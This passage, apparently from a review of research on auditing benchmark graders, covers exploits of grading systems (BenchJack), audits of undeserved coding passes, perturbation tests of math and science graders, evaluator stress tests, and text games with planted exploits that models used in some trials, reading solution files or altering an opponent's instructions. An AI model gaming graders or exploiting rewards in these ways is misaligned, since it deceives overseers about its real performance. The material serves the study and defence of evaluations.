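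These rates are far above those from attacks on single tasks. Zhong and colleagues could exploit only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, while BenchJack passed nearly all of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks it audited. Their attackers saw only the task description, but BenchJack could read the whole benchmark and needed to find only one fault shared across tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had another agent patch each benchmark. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The others left a shared environment or a similar design in place, so a new exploit could use the same weakness. On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

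A working exploit shows that a benchmark can give credit for no work, but it isn't evidence that any published score came from cheating. An attacker's score of zero after three rounds doesn't prove that a benchmark is secure, since another attacker might succeed.

### Auditing attempts that passed

To find out how many existing passes are undeserved, an auditor has to examine the attempts themselves. TestJack, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *TestJack*, does this for coding benchmarks. A model lists the requirements in the task's instructions, studies a passing patch for places where it may break them, and writes tests for those places. A test counts against the patch only if

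- the reference passes it,
- the patch fails it, and
- another model, which judges by the instructions and not by the reference, agrees that they require the tested behaviour.

The last condition prevents the rejection of patches merely because they differ from the reference. The developer can also rerun the test, so other people can examine the evidence for each rejection.

Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though that last figure rests on 28 attempts at two tasks. Removing the rejected passes lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. TestJack examined only passes, so the lower rate leaves out any correct attempts that the original tests failed and isn't an estimate of true reward.

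The method also depends on the reference being correct. If the reference breaks a requirement, every correct test of that requirement fails on it, and TestJack discards those tests.

A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it cost 85% less and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. But only 49.2% of its rejections agreed with the full audit, which had cleared the other 950 or so attempts. The researchers argue that sharing tests is sound because a valid test applies to every attempt at the task. If so, the full audit missed about 950 defective attempts, and the 34.4% figure is much too low. But they attribute most of the disagreement to unclear instructions, which led to tests of debatable requirements. In that case, many of the shared tests should not have been used to reject any attempt.

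An audit's result can depend heavily on how it interprets the task instructions. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original coding tasks, TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but their methods probably account for much of the gap. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two reviewing models both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, which Rajan treats as a lower bound. Running the code can show that two patches behave differently, but in both audits a model decided whether the difference was an error, and humans did not check these decisions at the scale of the audit.

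Results for SWE-bench Verified also differ between audits, this time mainly because each one counts something else.

| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Tasks passed by an exploit of the grading system | Nearly all of 500 |
| Rajan | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% to 57.8% of 49 |
| TestJack | Passing attempts by GPT-5.6 that break a requirement | 7.6% of 805 |

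These results are compatible, because a model that tries to solve the tasks may never trigger a fault that would let it pass them all. The share of undeserved passes is the most useful of the three for reading a leaderboard, but the shared fault matters more for training.

### Changing answers in known ways

All of these audits need a judge, usually a model, to decide whether an attempt is wrong. For some graders, an auditor can do without a judge by starting from a correct answer and making a change that is certain to keep it correct or make it wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used this method to test four graders of mathematics answers. If the correct answer is "12", rejecting it with a full stop added is a false negative, and accepting "13" is a false positive.

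Xin collected 307,420 grader verdicts. Graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in ways they were supposed to handle. Even two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of answers. In the library's default setting, 93.0% of the failures were caused by spaces and punctuation and would be easy to repair.

One grader accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none below that. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, which is 1 for an answer of 10,000 and 10 for an answer of 100,000. It accepted 16.0% of all off-by-one answers, but that average doesn't show the threshold. It also crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the correct rewrites. Xin counts these cases separately because a crash isn't a judgement and needs a different repair.

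These tests confirm individual errors without a judge. They don't measure how often a model would write such answers, so the 53.8% isn't an estimate of lost reward in training. They also cover only the kinds of change the auditor thought of.

The method also works for scientific outputs. Rajan damaged the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, for instance by rescaling, adding noise or removing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. Rajan's earlier attacks had exploited none of these five, because an attacker looks for a shortcut, and a grader that is too tolerant may not have one. Four of the five now have a repair that accepts the reference output and rejects all the damaged versions. For the fifth, a specialist has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

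No rewrite of an essay or a piece of advice is certain to keep its quality the same. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes controlled changes to the text and then checks that the meaning has survived. Suppose a judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, but only 5 after someone removes the headings and bold type. Three of the points came from formatting, and a policy could earn them without improving the content.

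Akter and colleagues evaluated the test on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from reinforcement learning environments such as video games and simulated robots. They report that 78.4% of the flagged episodes were cases of reward hacking (precision) and that the test flagged 81.7% of all such cases (recall). On 1,200 language model outputs, precision was 74.2% and recall was 78.6%.

The reinforcement learning figures warrant caution. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes, and the same 54.6% reduction in hacking after countermeasures, for a different method. That method combined six detectors, which looked for signs such as a falling correlation between proxy and true reward, and had no test based on controlled changes. The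 newer framework may include the older detectors, but in that case the figures are weak evidence that the controlled changes themselves work.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. Experts found it in 21.3% of the episodes, so the reported figures imply that the test flagged about 6% of honest ones. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking, the same test's precision would fall to about 21%. Reviewers can use the test to find suspicious episodes, but a flag alone doesn't prove that an episode contains an exploit.

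### Planted exploits

An auditor who plants an exploit in an environment can record exactly when a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added such exploits to 21 text games. Depending on the game, a model could find a file with the solution, a bug in the rules, or a way to read or change its opponent's instructions. A program recorded each use, so no judge was needed to count them.

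Twelve models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of trials on average, but how often a model used one kind of exploit was a poor guide to how often it used another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, used the bug in 36% of trials and the solution file in 1.8%. In a separate experiment with five models, exploitation generally became more common as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

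Planted exploits measure how a model responds to a chance to cheat, not whether an existing grader can be exploited. A low hacking rate may mean that the model declined to cheat or that it never found the exploit. The program also counts a hack whenever the model reads the solution file, even if it was only looking through the files and didn't use what it found.

A developer could test an audit the same way, by planting known faults in a set of graders and counting how many the audit finds. If it finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 16 natural ones, the graders might contain about 20 natural faults. This estimate assumes planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. Planted faults are probably easier to find, because somebody already knew how to describe them, so the true number is likely higher.
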